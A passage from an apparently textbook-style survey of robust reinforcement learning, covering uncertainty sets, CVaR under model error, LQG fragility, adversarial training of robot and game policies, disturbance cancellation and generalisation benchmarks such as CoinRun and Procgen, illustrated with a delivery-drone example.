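- If p is either 0 or 1 and nothing in between, the agent can toss a coin once, see where it ends up, and choose correctly ever after. This guarantees 4.29.

The last policy needs memory, as optimal policies for general uncertainty sets sometimes do. It loses its advantage if the uncertainty set also includes the values of p between 0 and 1, because at p = 0.5 both actions are equally good and there is no better action to learn.

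### The cost of pessimism

Rectangular sets are too pessimistic when one unknown cause acts in many places. Suppose a steady wind blows all day from the west or the east, and the company doesn't know which. In a west wind, the drone loses 10 points on average at the first corner of its route and none at the second. In an east wind the losses are reversed, so the route loses 10 points on average either way. A rectangular set also includes the case where the wind blows from the west at the first corner and from the east at the second, for a loss of 20. The robust planner therefore chooses a detour that always loses 15, even though the original route would lose less in either wind.

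Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, tried to model uncertainty that is linked across states while keeping the problem tractable. They write every transition distribution as a fixed mixture of a few underlying factors. The adversary chooses the factors, so each choice affects many states. In two numerical examples, the resulting policies earned higher returns than policies robust to an s-rectangular set, both in the worst case and in the nominal model.

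Later theory reduced the appeal of this approach. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets are the only ones that work with step-by-step planning in general. The factor model works only if rewards do not depend on the next state, and in that case some rectangular set gives exactly the same answers. For example, if two states share a single factor, they have the same distribution over next states. The distribution that makes the next state as bad as possible is then the same for both, so the adversary would gain nothing by choosing separately for each. The earlier experiments can still be right if their s-rectangular sets were looser than the smallest one that contains the factor model. But in the wind example the adversary would choose different winds at the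 two corners, and step-by-step planning alone does not work for any set that keeps this conflict.

Another way to limit the adversary is to let it depart from the nominal model at most K times in a run. Mannor, Mebel and Xu called this "lightning does not strike twice" in 2012. Planning remains feasible if the state includes a count of the departures so far. Grand-Clément points out that this approach has a serious limitation, because the agent must observe the transition probabilities themselves and not only the next state. A drone can observe that a gust has moved it, for example, but not how likely the gust was.

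Planning for the worst case can also fail to distinguish better policies from worse ones. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one action reaches a rewarding state with probability ξ and another with probability 2ξ, where ξ may be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0 and every policy earns nothing, so all are optimal by the robust criterion. But the second action is better for every other ξ. At ξ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, it earns 6.2 and the first earns 4.5.

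Abate and colleagues therefore add a tie-breaking rule. Among the policies with the best worst case, they select one for which no other policy does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. They prove that such a policy always exists for the s-rectangular sets they study, and their algorithm finds it with little extra computation. The rule doesn't lower the worst-case return, but it helps only when there is a tie. In the example with the safe payment of 6, the robust choice is unique, so the planner still gives up the 2 points.

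### Choosing the distance and the radius

Most uncertainty sets consist of all distributions within some radius of a nominal distribution. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) defines several of the common shapes. The table adds two that limit how far the adversary can reweight outcomes.

| Set | What the adversary may do | Can it use outcomes with nominal probability zero? |
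|---|---|---|
| L1 (total variation) | Move up to σ of the probability anywhere | Yes |
| Weighted L1 | The same, but changes at some states use more of the budget | Yes |
| Interval | Set each probability anywhere between two bounds | Only if the upper bound is above zero |
| Wasserstein | Move probability at a cost that grows with the distance between states | Yes, most cheaply to nearby states |
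| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | Reweight outcomes, with an average log ratio of at most δ | No |
| Likelihood ratio | Multiply any probability by up to K | No |

The last column can make a large difference to the guarantee. In the example with the risky action, an L1 set with σ = 0.15 and a KL set with δ = 0.092 both let p fall from 0.9 to 0.75, and both give a guarantee of 5. Now add a third outcome that loses 1,000 points and never occurred in the data. The KL set still gives 5, but the L1 set lets the adversary move 15% of the probability to the new outcome, and the guarantee drops to −143.5. Neither answer is obviously right, because the KL set rules out anything that has never happened, while the L1 set treats every conceivable disaster as equally plausible. A Wasserstein set lies between them if the modeller can say which states are close to each other, for instance because they are positions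 in space.

KL sets are popular partly because the adversary's problem reduces to a search over one number. For next-state values V, the minimum equals

max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E[exp(−V/λ)] − λδ },

where E is the average under the nominal distribution. The first part is exponential utility with β = −1/λ, so each step of KL-robust planning is a risk-averse step with a charge for the radius. In the example the best λ is about 18.2. The utility is then 6.68, the charge is 1.68, and the difference is the familiar 5.

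A radius of zero gives ordinary planning. With a large enough radius, the adversary can make the worst possible outcome certain. For a KL set, the radius needed is δ = log(1/p), where p is the probability of that outcome. In the example, p is 0.1, so the radius is log 10, or about 2.3, and the guarantee is −10.

Between these extremes, practitioners usually base the radius on a confidence interval, so transitions with more observations get a smaller radius. This protects against having too little data, but not against data from an environment that differs from the real one. A million simulated flights will shrink the set around the simulator's probabilities, whether or not the real ones are inside it. The company then has to choose the radius from experience with real flights, or by judgement.

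### What robust planning and learning require

Planning itself now takes fairly little computation in theory. Zhong and Ye prove that, for a fixed discount factor, planning with L1, weighted L1, interval or Wasserstein sets takes a number of arithmetic operations that depends only on the size of the problem, not on how many digits its probabilities have. Their method alternates between finding the worst case for the current policy and improving the policy. They also show how to write the whole problem as a single linear program if the set is sa-rectangular and defined by linear constraints.

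Neither result extends to every case. If the discount factor is part of the input, a linear program of manageable size would yield a fast algorithm for parity games, an algorithm researchers had long sought without success. Under s-rectangularity, the exact answer may be irrational. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and only whole-number constraints, the optimal policy chooses the first action with probability √3 − 1.

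Learning also raises the question of how many samples the agent needs. The theory usually assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the agent chooses. In ordinary reinforcement learning with S states and A actions, coming within Δ of the best expected return takes about SA / ((1 − γ)³Δ²) samples. With 1,000 state-action pairs, γ = 0.99 and Δ = 1, the formula gives a billion samples. Such formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors, so only the ratios between them are informative.

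Robust learning can need fewer samples than that. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, cite a result for total variation sets of radius δ that replaces one factor of 1/(1 − γ) with the smaller of 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). At δ = 0.1, this reduces the billion samples to 100 million. A likely reason is that the adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability δ at every step, so the states cannot differ much in value and the learner has less to estimate. However, the learner is approaching the best worst-case return, which is a lower target.

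For KL sets, the number of samples needed also depends on p_min, the smallest nonzero transition probability in the nominal model. Early bounds contained the factor exp(1/(1 − γ)), which is about 2.7 × 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99. The best bound before Wang and colleagues was SA / (p_min(1 − γ)⁴Δ²), which gives 10¹⁴ samples in the example if p_min = 0.001.

Their new bound is unexpectedly higher at a radius of δ = 0.01, where it is about 10¹¹ samples, than at much smaller or larger radii. For δ below 0.0001, a billion samples are enough, as in ordinary learning. Once δ exceeds log(1/p_min), about 6.9, the requirement drops to SA/p_min, or a million. At that radius the adversary can make any possible outcome certain, so the learner needs to know which outcomes can occur but not how often. For radii in the middle of the range, the true requirement could still be up to 100 times lower than the new bound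 in this example.

These results all concern problems where every state can be listed in a table and samples are available on request. Neither is true for a drone with continuous positions and a neural network.

### CVaR as protection against a wrong model

CVaR also gives some protection against model error, because it equals the lowest expected return that an adversary can force by multiplying the probability of any complete run by up to 1/α. Chow and colleagues show that the lowest expected return is still exactly the CVaR at α when the adversary instead multiplies the transition probabilities at each step, as long as the results are still probabilities and the product of the factors along any run is at most 1/α.

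The probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities, so limiting the product of the factors applied to them limits the change to the probability of the whole run. Chow and colleagues state the theorem with factors that each depend only on the current and previous states, but Grand-Clément shows that in general the factors must depend on the whole history of the run.

In the two-leg delivery, α was 20%, so the adversary has a budget of 5. It uses all of it on the first leg, raising the probability of a delay from 10% to 50%. Delayed flights take the short cut and return −80 on average, while the others return 0, so the overall average is −40, which is the CVaR of that plan. After a delay, the adversary has no budget left to change the odds on the short cut.

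This budget is the main difference from a rectangular set. At α = 5%, the adversary can double the probability of a bad transition four times in a run, for a factor of 16, but not five times. A rectangular set that allows doubling at every step would let it multiply the probability of a 15-step run by up to 32,768. Chow and colleagues cite Osogami's earlier result that applying a risk measure at every step is equivalent to planning with a rectangular set. This explains why the resulting policies are so cautious.

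They also tested the idea on a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. Using the original map, they computed one policy to minimise average cost and another to minimise CVaR at α = 11%. They then moved each obstacle by one cell with probability one half and ran each policy 400 times on the altered maps. The risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy 5 times. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's average cost was only 4% higher than the risk-neutral policy's.

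Later work found a flaw in the recursion behind the CVaR policy, so the policy may not have been the best available, but the failure counts are still valid. They do not follow from the theorem, which only covers errors that multiply the model's probabilities. If an obstacle appears in a cell that the original map showed as free, it creates a collision to which the model gave probability zero, and multiplying zero leaves it at zero. The cautious policy probably survived because it kept its distance from all obstacles.

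The budget also runs out quickly when the model repeats the same small error. If a run has 200 steps and the model understates the probability of each transition by 1.5%, the factors multiply to almost 20, and the budget at α = 5% is 20. The guarantee does not cover a somewhat larger error, or the same error over a longer run.

Moreover, the theorem protects the average return, not the CVaR. A company that wants a good CVaR even if its model is wrong needs a stricter criterion, the worst CVaR over a set of models. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ni and Lai (2024) find that if the models in the set can multiply the original model's probabilities by up to K, the worst CVaR at level α equals the original model's CVaR at level α/K. A company that cares about the worst 10% of flights and allows for K = 2 would plan for the worst 5%. This works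 if K limits the change in probability over a complete run, but Ni and Lai state the limit for single transitions, and a factor of K at each of T steps can compound to Kᵀ.

A smaller α enlarges the budget but doesn't add new events to the model. If the simulator contains no motor failures, their probability is zero and remains zero when multiplied by twenty.

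## Disturbances, faults and opponents

A cautious objective or an uncertainty set can give more weight to a rare event that the simulator produces, such as a violent gust once in a thousand flights. A disturbance, by contrast, is an event that had zero probability in the training model, such as a cracked propeller or a late command. Wind is a disturbance for a drone that trained in still air, but not for Tang and colleagues' drone, whose training model included wind.

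### Optimal control without a safety margin

Control engineers learned in the 1970s that an optimal policy can handle such events very badly. They could compute the optimal policy exactly for a class of problems called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG). In these problems, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the command, plus random noise. The sensors are also noisy, and the cost is the squared deviation from a target plus the squared effort. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, show that LQG is a special case of reinforcement learning with partial observations.

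The optimal LQG controller has two parts. A Kalman filter estimates the state from the measurements and the commands already sent, and a feedback rule sets the next command in proportion to that estimate. If the controller can measure the whole state, it needs no filter. In the standard continuous-time case, the optimal feedback rule then keeps the system stable even if the motor is only a little over half as strong as the model assumes, or many times stronger. In 1978 John Doyle showed that once the filter is added, no tolerance for such errors is guaranteed.

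His counterexample has two state variables and one motor. Let m be the motor's true strength divided by its strength in the model. The system becomes unstable if m exceeds

1 + 1/(df), with f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Here f is the strength of the feedback, which grows with the penalty q on deviations, and d is the strength of the filter's corrections, which grows with the size σ of the random pushes. If q and σ are both 1,000, a motor 0.09% stronger than the model makes the system unstable. Even if both are close to zero, the limit is only 6.25%.

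The filter predicts how far each command will move the system, subtracts this from the measured motion, and treats the difference as a random push. If the motor is slightly stronger than the model assumes, part of that difference comes from the controller's own command. The controller then reacts to its own action as if it were noise, and high values of d and f amplify the mistake each time. Those high values are still optimal in the model, where deviations are heavily penalised, pushes are large and the motor has exactly the stated strength. The objective includes only the average penalty at m = 1, so it doesn't limit the penalty at m = 1.001.

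Reinforcement learning also finds fragile policies. Venkataraman and Seiler ran a policy search on a version of Doyle's example with 0.1-second time steps, using 30,000 random starting points and 100 gradient steps from each. They computed the gradients exactly, so a shortage of data can't explain the fragility. The best policy had a cost 8.3% above the optimum and became unstable with a motor 1.1% stronger or 3.7% weaker than the model. The exact optimum tolerates a motor only 0.07% stronger or 2% weaker. Two robots from the same production line could easily differ by more than these margins.

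They remedy this by randomly perturbing the commands during training. Larger perturbations widen the margin but worsen the average cost. The method widened the margins in Doyle's example and in a simple model of a flexible body.

### Where a disturbance enters

Motor strength is only one of the things that can change between training and use.

| Entry point | Example for a drone | What changes |
|---|---|---|
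| Body or environment | A heavier parcel, a gust | The next state that follows an action |
| Sensors | A drifting position signal, a blurred camera | What the policy observes, but not the true state |
| Actuators | A worn motor | The action that the drone carries out |
| Timing | A slow radio link | When observations arrive and commands take effect |
| Other agents | A rival drone in the alley | The next state, partly in response to the policy itself |

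Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark of robust learning methods, measured how much several kinds of disturbance reduce performance. They tested the two methods that had performed best overall, each on a hopping robot and a pushing task. Changes to the physics did the most harm in both tasks. In the hopping task, delays were second, lowering the score by about two thirds, because the robot falls if it corrects its balance too late. In the pushing task, a displaced goal reduced the score by about a quarter. When several changes acted at once, both methods lost more than half of their normal score.

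The size of a disturbance poorly predicts its effect. Chen and colleagues also tested a robot policy that uses camera images and written instructions. It kept 95% of its performance under the strongest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest blur. The strongest change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did, but it barely reduced performance.

Delays also break the Markov property. A command that the drone has sent but not yet carried out affects where it will go next, but doesn't appear in its observation. The standard repair, described in *DiAReL* (Malmir, Josifovski and colleagues, 2023), is to add the most recent commands to the observation. For a robot arm with two moving joints, 50 control steps per second and delays of up to 0.3 seconds, this adds 30 numbers to an observation of five. The repair is correct in theory, but in the paper's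 tests, policies given the added commands learned more slowly than policies without them and were still worse after ten million training steps.

### Training against an adversary

Designers can't list every disturbance in advance, so some of them train a second agent to look for harmful ones. The best-known version comes from Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL). At each step the policy, which they call the protagonist, chooses an action a, and the adversary chooses a force b to apply to the robot. They play a zero-sum game, in which the adversary's reward is the protagonist's with the sign reversed:

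max over μ of min over ν of E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ], with aₜ from μ and bₜ from ν.

Computing the solution of such a game is too expensive for a robot with continuous states and actions, so the algorithm alternates:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the protagonist for several rounds.
2. Hold the protagonist fixed and train the adversary for several rounds.
3. Repeat until neither improves much.

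If the adversary never changed, the protagonist would learn to withstand only one pattern of pushes. The designer also has to limit the adversary's force, since a strong enough adversary can make any task impossible. Setting the limit to zero makes the method the same as ordinary training.

Pinto and colleagues used five simulated tasks: a pole balanced on a cart, a swimmer, and three running or hopping robots. The adversary pushed on chosen points, such as the hopper's foot or the walker's two feet. For each task they trained 50 policies with the adversary and 50 without, from different random starting points. Some learned attacks were subtle. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of motion, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed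 down.

Even with no disturbance in the test, the best policy trained with an adversary earned 7% more reward than the best ordinary policy on the running robot (the "half-cheetah") and 8% more on the walker. It earned about 1% less on the swimmer and the hopper, and both methods had a perfect score on the pole. The adversarially trained policies also kept more of their reward when the test robot had a different mass or friction with the ground.

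That last result matters most because the adversary never changed mass or friction. Pinto and colleagues had predicted it, arguing that many modelling errors act like extra forces. Higher friction, for example, adds a force at the foot against the direction of motion. The argument doesn't extend to a delay or a faulty camera, because pushing on the foot can't imitate either one. The robust policies again did better when tested against newly trained adversaries, but those adversaries pushed on the same points as the ones in training.

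Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, avoid training a second agent. If the equations of motion are known and the command enters them linearly, a formula gives the worst disturbance of a given size. For a disturbance that acts directly on the state, it is a step of length α in the direction in which the value V falls fastest:

ξ = −α ∇V / ‖∇V‖.

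They derive similar formulas for disturbances to the actions, the observations and the parameters of the model, and apply all four during training.

### Perturbed actions and perturbed observations

An adversary that overrides the agent's commands poses a different problem from one that falsifies its sensors. In 2019 Tessler, Efroni and Mannor defined two versions of the problem of overridden commands. In the probabilistic version, the adversary replaces the agent's action with probability α. In the noisy version, the agent always carries out a mixture of (1 − α) times its own action plus α times the adversary's.

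Suppose a drone commands a sideways thrust of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, the adversary always commands −1, and α is 0.1. In the noisy version, the drone gets 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35 at every step. In the probabilistic version, it gets 0.5 on nine steps out of ten on average and −1 on the other, so its mean thrust is also 0.35. The drone can correct the steady loss in the noisy version by commanding 0.67, which yields the intended 0.5. But no command prevents the occasional full reversal in the probabilistic version, so the drone has to stay far enough from walls to survive one. The noisy version is a reasonable model of a worn motor or a heavier load, and the probabilistic version is a reasonable model of a sudden fault.

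In 2020 Huan Zhang and colleagues defined the corresponding problem for observations, the state-adversarial MDP. When the true state is s, the adversary shows the agent another state ν(s) from a permitted neighbourhood of s, such as all positions within a metre. The agent chooses its action for ν(s), but the next state and the reward follow from the true s. The adversary can therefore affect the outcome only by changing the agent's action, and it has no effect if the policy takes the same action everywhere in the neighbourhood. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues added a training penalty for policies whose actions change sharply between neighbouring observations.

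Sometimes a small change in state sharply changes the best action. Suppose a drone is heading for a pole and should pass on the left if it is 30 centimetres left of centre and on the right if it is 30 centimetres right of centre. An adversary that can shift the observed position by a metre can make either case look like the other. A drone that always passes on the same side is safe in one case and crashes in the other, and one that picks a side with equal probability crashes half the time in both. No policy based on the current observation is best in both cases. Zhang and colleagues proved that this can happen when an adversary perturbs observations, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a policy that is optimal from every state. Perturbed actions don't cause this difficulty, because the drone can still observe which side of the pole it is on.

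Past observations can help, since a drone that was left of the pole a moment ago is probably still there. Later work by the same group combined a policy that has memory with an adversary that learns, and trained them alternately, as in RARL.

### Opponents that learn

Another player can't tamper with the policy's sensors or motors, but it can act in ways that make the policy fail. In 2019 Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this in simulated games where two robots wrestled or one tried to run past the other. The victims had learned by self-play (playing against copies of themselves). The researchers froze each victim's policy and trained a new opponent against it. Many of the new opponents won without playing well. Some fell over or moved oddly, and the victim then lost its balance. Victims often did better when they could no longer observe the opponent's position, which suggests that unfamiliar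 observations, rather than physical force, caused the failures.

Go provided a harder test, because programs had been far stronger than the best humans for years. In 2022 Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, one of the strongest programs. The opponent won the great majority of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level, yet ordinary amateurs could beat it easily. Its most successful strategy was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the opponent then surrounded. KataGo detected the danger too late. Human players learned the strategy and used it to beat strong programs.

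Self-play is a kind of adversarial training in which an agent plays millions of games against an opponent that keeps improving. It still left KataGo with a large weakness, because its copies never tried this plan against each other often enough to learn how to counter it.

In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on positions from known attacks, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defended programs resisted the original attack, but newly trained opponents beat all of them. Similarly, a delivery drone's policy that survives one trained opponent may still lose to the next, particularly if that opponent can practise against a copy of the policy.

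### Estimating a disturbance and cancelling it

Adversarial training produces one fixed policy for every disturbance. The alternative is to measure the disturbance during the flight and respond to it. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control*, leave the trained policy unchanged and add a second controller, which repeats four steps up to a thousand times a second:

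1. Use the nominal model to predict how the robot should be moving.
2. Compare the prediction with the measured motion. The difference gives an estimate of the total disturbance, whatever its causes.
3. Separate the part that the motors can cancel directly, called the matched disturbance, from the rest.
4. Smooth the matched part with a filter and subtract it from the policy's command.

If this works, the robot moves almost as it did in the training model, and the policy faces a familiar problem.

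In simulation, Cheng and colleagues applied the added controller to a drone whose policy came from a planning algorithm rather than from trial and error. In one set of ten flights, two propellers lost up to half their effectiveness. In another, the mass and inertia were two to five times their normal values, as if the drone carried different parcels. The drone stayed close to its ideal path in both sets, but did less well in a horizontal wind. A drone's propellers push only along its axis, so it has to tilt before it can resist a sideways force, which makes part of the disturbance unmatched.

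The experiments also used real hardware, a two-link arm with a motor only at the first joint, which had to swing up and balance. The table lists the number of successes under five altered conditions: a motor at half strength, an added weight, two combinations of weak motor and weight, and the pull of a rubber band.

| Policy | Alone | With the added controller |
|---|---|---|
| PILCO, which learns a model from little data | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
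| Soft actor-critic, a standard model-free method | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Soft actor-critic with randomised simulators | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Every policy succeeded when nothing was altered, with or without the extra controller. Five conditions are too few to estimate success rates precisely, but the first two policies improved greatly without retraining. The last row suggests that robust training and cancellation work well together.

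Cancellation requires a smooth nominal model that the command enters linearly. The motors also need spare strength, because a motor already at full power can't add thrust. The theory assumes accurate measurements, so if a position sensor drifts, the controller will try to cancel a movement that never happened. A slow filter misses quick gusts, but a fast one can cause vibration. In one test, Cheng and colleagues had to slow the filter down for the policy in the last row, because that policy already reacted strongly to small errors.

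Another option is to give the estimate to the policy instead of cancelling the disturbance. The policy can then change its plan, as Tang and colleagues' drone did when the crosswind reversed. Malmir and colleagues point out that cancellation requires accurate knowledge of the delay between a command and its effect. They trained a network to infer from the arm's observed movement which command would have produced that movement in the undisturbed simulator. The difference between the inferred command and the one sent is the estimated disturbance, and the policy receives the last 15 estimates as part of its observation.

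The arm had to reach a target and stay there while a constant disturbance, half the size of the maximum command, acted on each of its two joints. In simulation and on the real arm, the policies with disturbance estimates held the target most steadily, while the policies without them tended to oscillate around it. But when Malmir and colleagues removed the disturbance, a conventional controller with no learning beat all the trained policies on every measure.

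### Timidity and blind spots

Critics of adversarial training argue that training for the worst case makes a policy too cautious in ordinary conditions. Kim and Sreenath (2026) tested this in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (RAPO), using a simulated drone that had to move a load hanging from a cable along a set path. The harder test used a heavier load, a longer cable and random forces up to twice as large as those in training. The errors below exclude flights that crashed.

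| Method | Error, training conditions | Error, harder conditions | Crashes, harder conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| Randomised simulators | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| Training on the worst simulated runs | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RARL and training on the worst runs both reduced accuracy in normal conditions, as the critics would expect. RAPO barely reduced it. RAPO trains on a collection of simulators with different physical parameters, rather than against an agent that pushes the drone. It gives more weight to the simulators in which the policy does badly, and it lowers its estimates of future reward toward the worse of the outcomes that the simulators predict. Limits on both adjustments keep the training from concentrating entirely on the worst case.

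The crash figures are less reliable than the errors. Kim and Sreenath report 20 flights per method, but 20 flights cannot produce a crash rate of 12% or 16%. If RAPO had no crashes in 20 flights, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14%. The method also takes more computation per step, and it can select only from outcomes that at least one of its simulators predicts.

On real hardware, robust training can make a policy more forceful instead of more cautious. Lutter and colleagues trained policies to swing up and balance two kinds of pendulum, then attached small weights. The robust policy made nearly the same movements whatever the weight, while the other policies' movements began to vary. It did this by applying large forces as soon as the pendulum left its intended path. On the pendulum mounted on a cart, those forces also overcame the friction that held other policies back. In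 simulation with the correct model, however, the robust policy scored somewhat lower than its ordinary counterpart, and a second version of the algorithm could not learn the task at all against an adversary of the same strength. It succeeded against a weaker one.

The same experiment gives some support to another objection, that training covers only the disturbances the adversary can produce. On a pendulum with very little friction, small delays in the control loop made the robust policy switch rapidly between large forces while balancing. None of the four adversaries had been able to cause delays, and the forceful reactions that protected the policy against added weight made it more sensitive to them.

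Training against disturbances can also protect a policy from much larger ones of the same kind. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee*, trained a cart-pole policy to keep its total cost below a fixed multiple of the total size of the disturbances. Their adversary was rewarded for the cost it caused and penalised for the size of its pushes. The pushes were at most a quarter of the cart's own maximum force in training, but the test used sudden pushes of four to six times that maximum. The policy could still recover from these, while RARL and the other methods almost always failed.

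Chen and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 14 robust and six standard methods under 220 altered conditions. The robust methods scored higher on average at every level of severity, but their lead fell from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the most severe, on a scale where 100 is a fixed reference score for each task. The kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do best. A method trained against false observations also led the tests with perturbed actions, and one trained on randomised physics also led the tests with delayed actions. The methods build on different learning algorithms, so some of these differences may come from the algorithms rather than the disturbances in training.

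## Losing competence in unfamiliar situations

A delivery drone can fail even if nothing disturbs it and the physics in its simulator is right. A drone trained in 200 simulated districts will cope with a real district that was not among them if it learned how to fly around buildings, but it may crash if it learned only where the buildings stood in those 200.

### Contexts and the generalisation gap

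A contextual MDP describes a family of related tasks. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) defines it as sets of contexts, states and actions, a discount factor, and a function that assigns an MDP to each context. The MDPs share states and actions but can differ in transition probabilities and rewards. The context stays fixed during an episode. For the drone, it might include the parcel's weight as well as the street plan.

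Let J(π, c) be the expected return of policy π in context c. Training on N contexts maximises the average

J_train(π) = (1/N) Σ J(π, cᵢ),

but the company cares about

J_new(π) = E[ J(π, c) ], with c from the contexts that occur in use.

The generalisation gap is J_train(π) − J_new(π). *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao et al., 2026) points out that a gap typically appears even when the training contexts come from the same distribution as the new ones. This happens because training selects the policy that does best in the N training contexts, and some of its advantage comes from their peculiarities. With more training contexts, there are fewer peculiarities to exploit and the gap shrinks.

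That argument fails if the new contexts come from outside the training distribution. A drone trained in a million suburban districts may have learned nothing about cranes. It also matters how far outside the distribution the new contexts are. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) trained agents on simulated robots with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values, then tested them at 1.0 and 2.0 times. Neither test value occurred in training, but the agent can interpolate to 1.0 because it lies between the training values, whereas it has to extrapolate to reach 2.0.

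Chapman and colleagues observe that generalising from a few contexts is impossible without further knowledge of how contexts differ. Their method assumes that the agent knows how a small change in the context would alter each step. For example, if the equations of motion show how a slightly heavier parcel would change the drone's next velocity, the agent can use a recorded step with a 1 kg parcel to approximate the same step with a 1.1 kg parcel. For a fixed policy, they prove that the resulting error in estimated returns is at most proportional to the square of the distance from the training context, so doubling the distance can quadruple the error. The method works for weights and friction coefficients but not for street plans, because no equation describes how a small change in a street plan would alter each step.

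### CoinRun and Procgen

For years, researchers mostly tested agents on the same game levels they had trained on, which cannot reveal a generalisation gap. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure this gap in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The character starts at the left of each level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. (Since the coin is always at the far right, an agent could also succeed by learning to run right, which is a standard example of goal misgeneralisation.) A program generates each level from a number, so the number of possible levels is practically unlimited.

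They trained some agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, each for 256 million steps. The test levels came from the same distribution. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by two kinds of neural network.

| Training levels | Three-layer network, training levels | Three-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
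|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, an agent with an almost perfect training score failed on a third of new levels. The deeper network generalised better when trained on 500 or more levels, despite its greater capacity to memorise. Agents needed far more varied training levels to generalise in mazes. Those trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 100,000 training mazes.

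For agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels, several standard remedies from image recognition, such as penalising large network weights or masking random patches of the screen, narrowed the gap between performance on those levels and on new ones. Making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of them, whether by occasionally replacing an action with a random one or by rewarding the policy for varying its actions. Combining remedies helped little more.

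*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games of which CoinRun was the first, to check whether these results held more widely. Agents strongly overfitted small sets of levels in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their performance on those levels and on new ones. In some games the gap was small only because the agent did badly on both, so a small gap alone is not evidence of a good policy.

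In another experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order and restarted from the first after each failure, much as in the older Atari benchmark. In most games, they became competent at the first several levels. When the levels came in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Procgen soon became a standard test. A competition at the 2020 NeurIPS conference used it to compare methods. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes the competition, which its organisers believed was the first to isolate generalisation across a broad set of generated tasks. By the time of *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it was common to train on 200 levels of each game and test on the full distribution. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive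 Representations* (2024) used CoinRun to test agents outside the training distribution. The agents trained on 500 levels and then had to adapt to harder ones with new enemies.

### When the best training policy is the wrong choice

A company can rarely collect data from 10,000 districts, so it usually has to work with a fixed training set. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in this case, a policy that is optimal in every training context may not be the best policy for new contexts.

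Their first example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every map from the training zoos perfectly, so reading the map is optimal in each of them. But if it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek in a new zoo.

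The map determines where the otters are, so the task is fully observed in the usual sense, and a robot that could read all such maps would need no other information. But the training maps are consistent with many ways of reading a new map, and the robot does not know which is right, so the otters' location is in effect hidden from it.

The second example lets the agent correct a mistake. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to say which of ten types it is. The episode ends when it guesses correctly. After each wrong guess, it loses 1 point and has to guess again for the same picture. In training, the optimal policy names the right type on the first guess. A standard algorithm therefore learns to give one fixed answer to each picture, and repeats that answer even when it is wrong.

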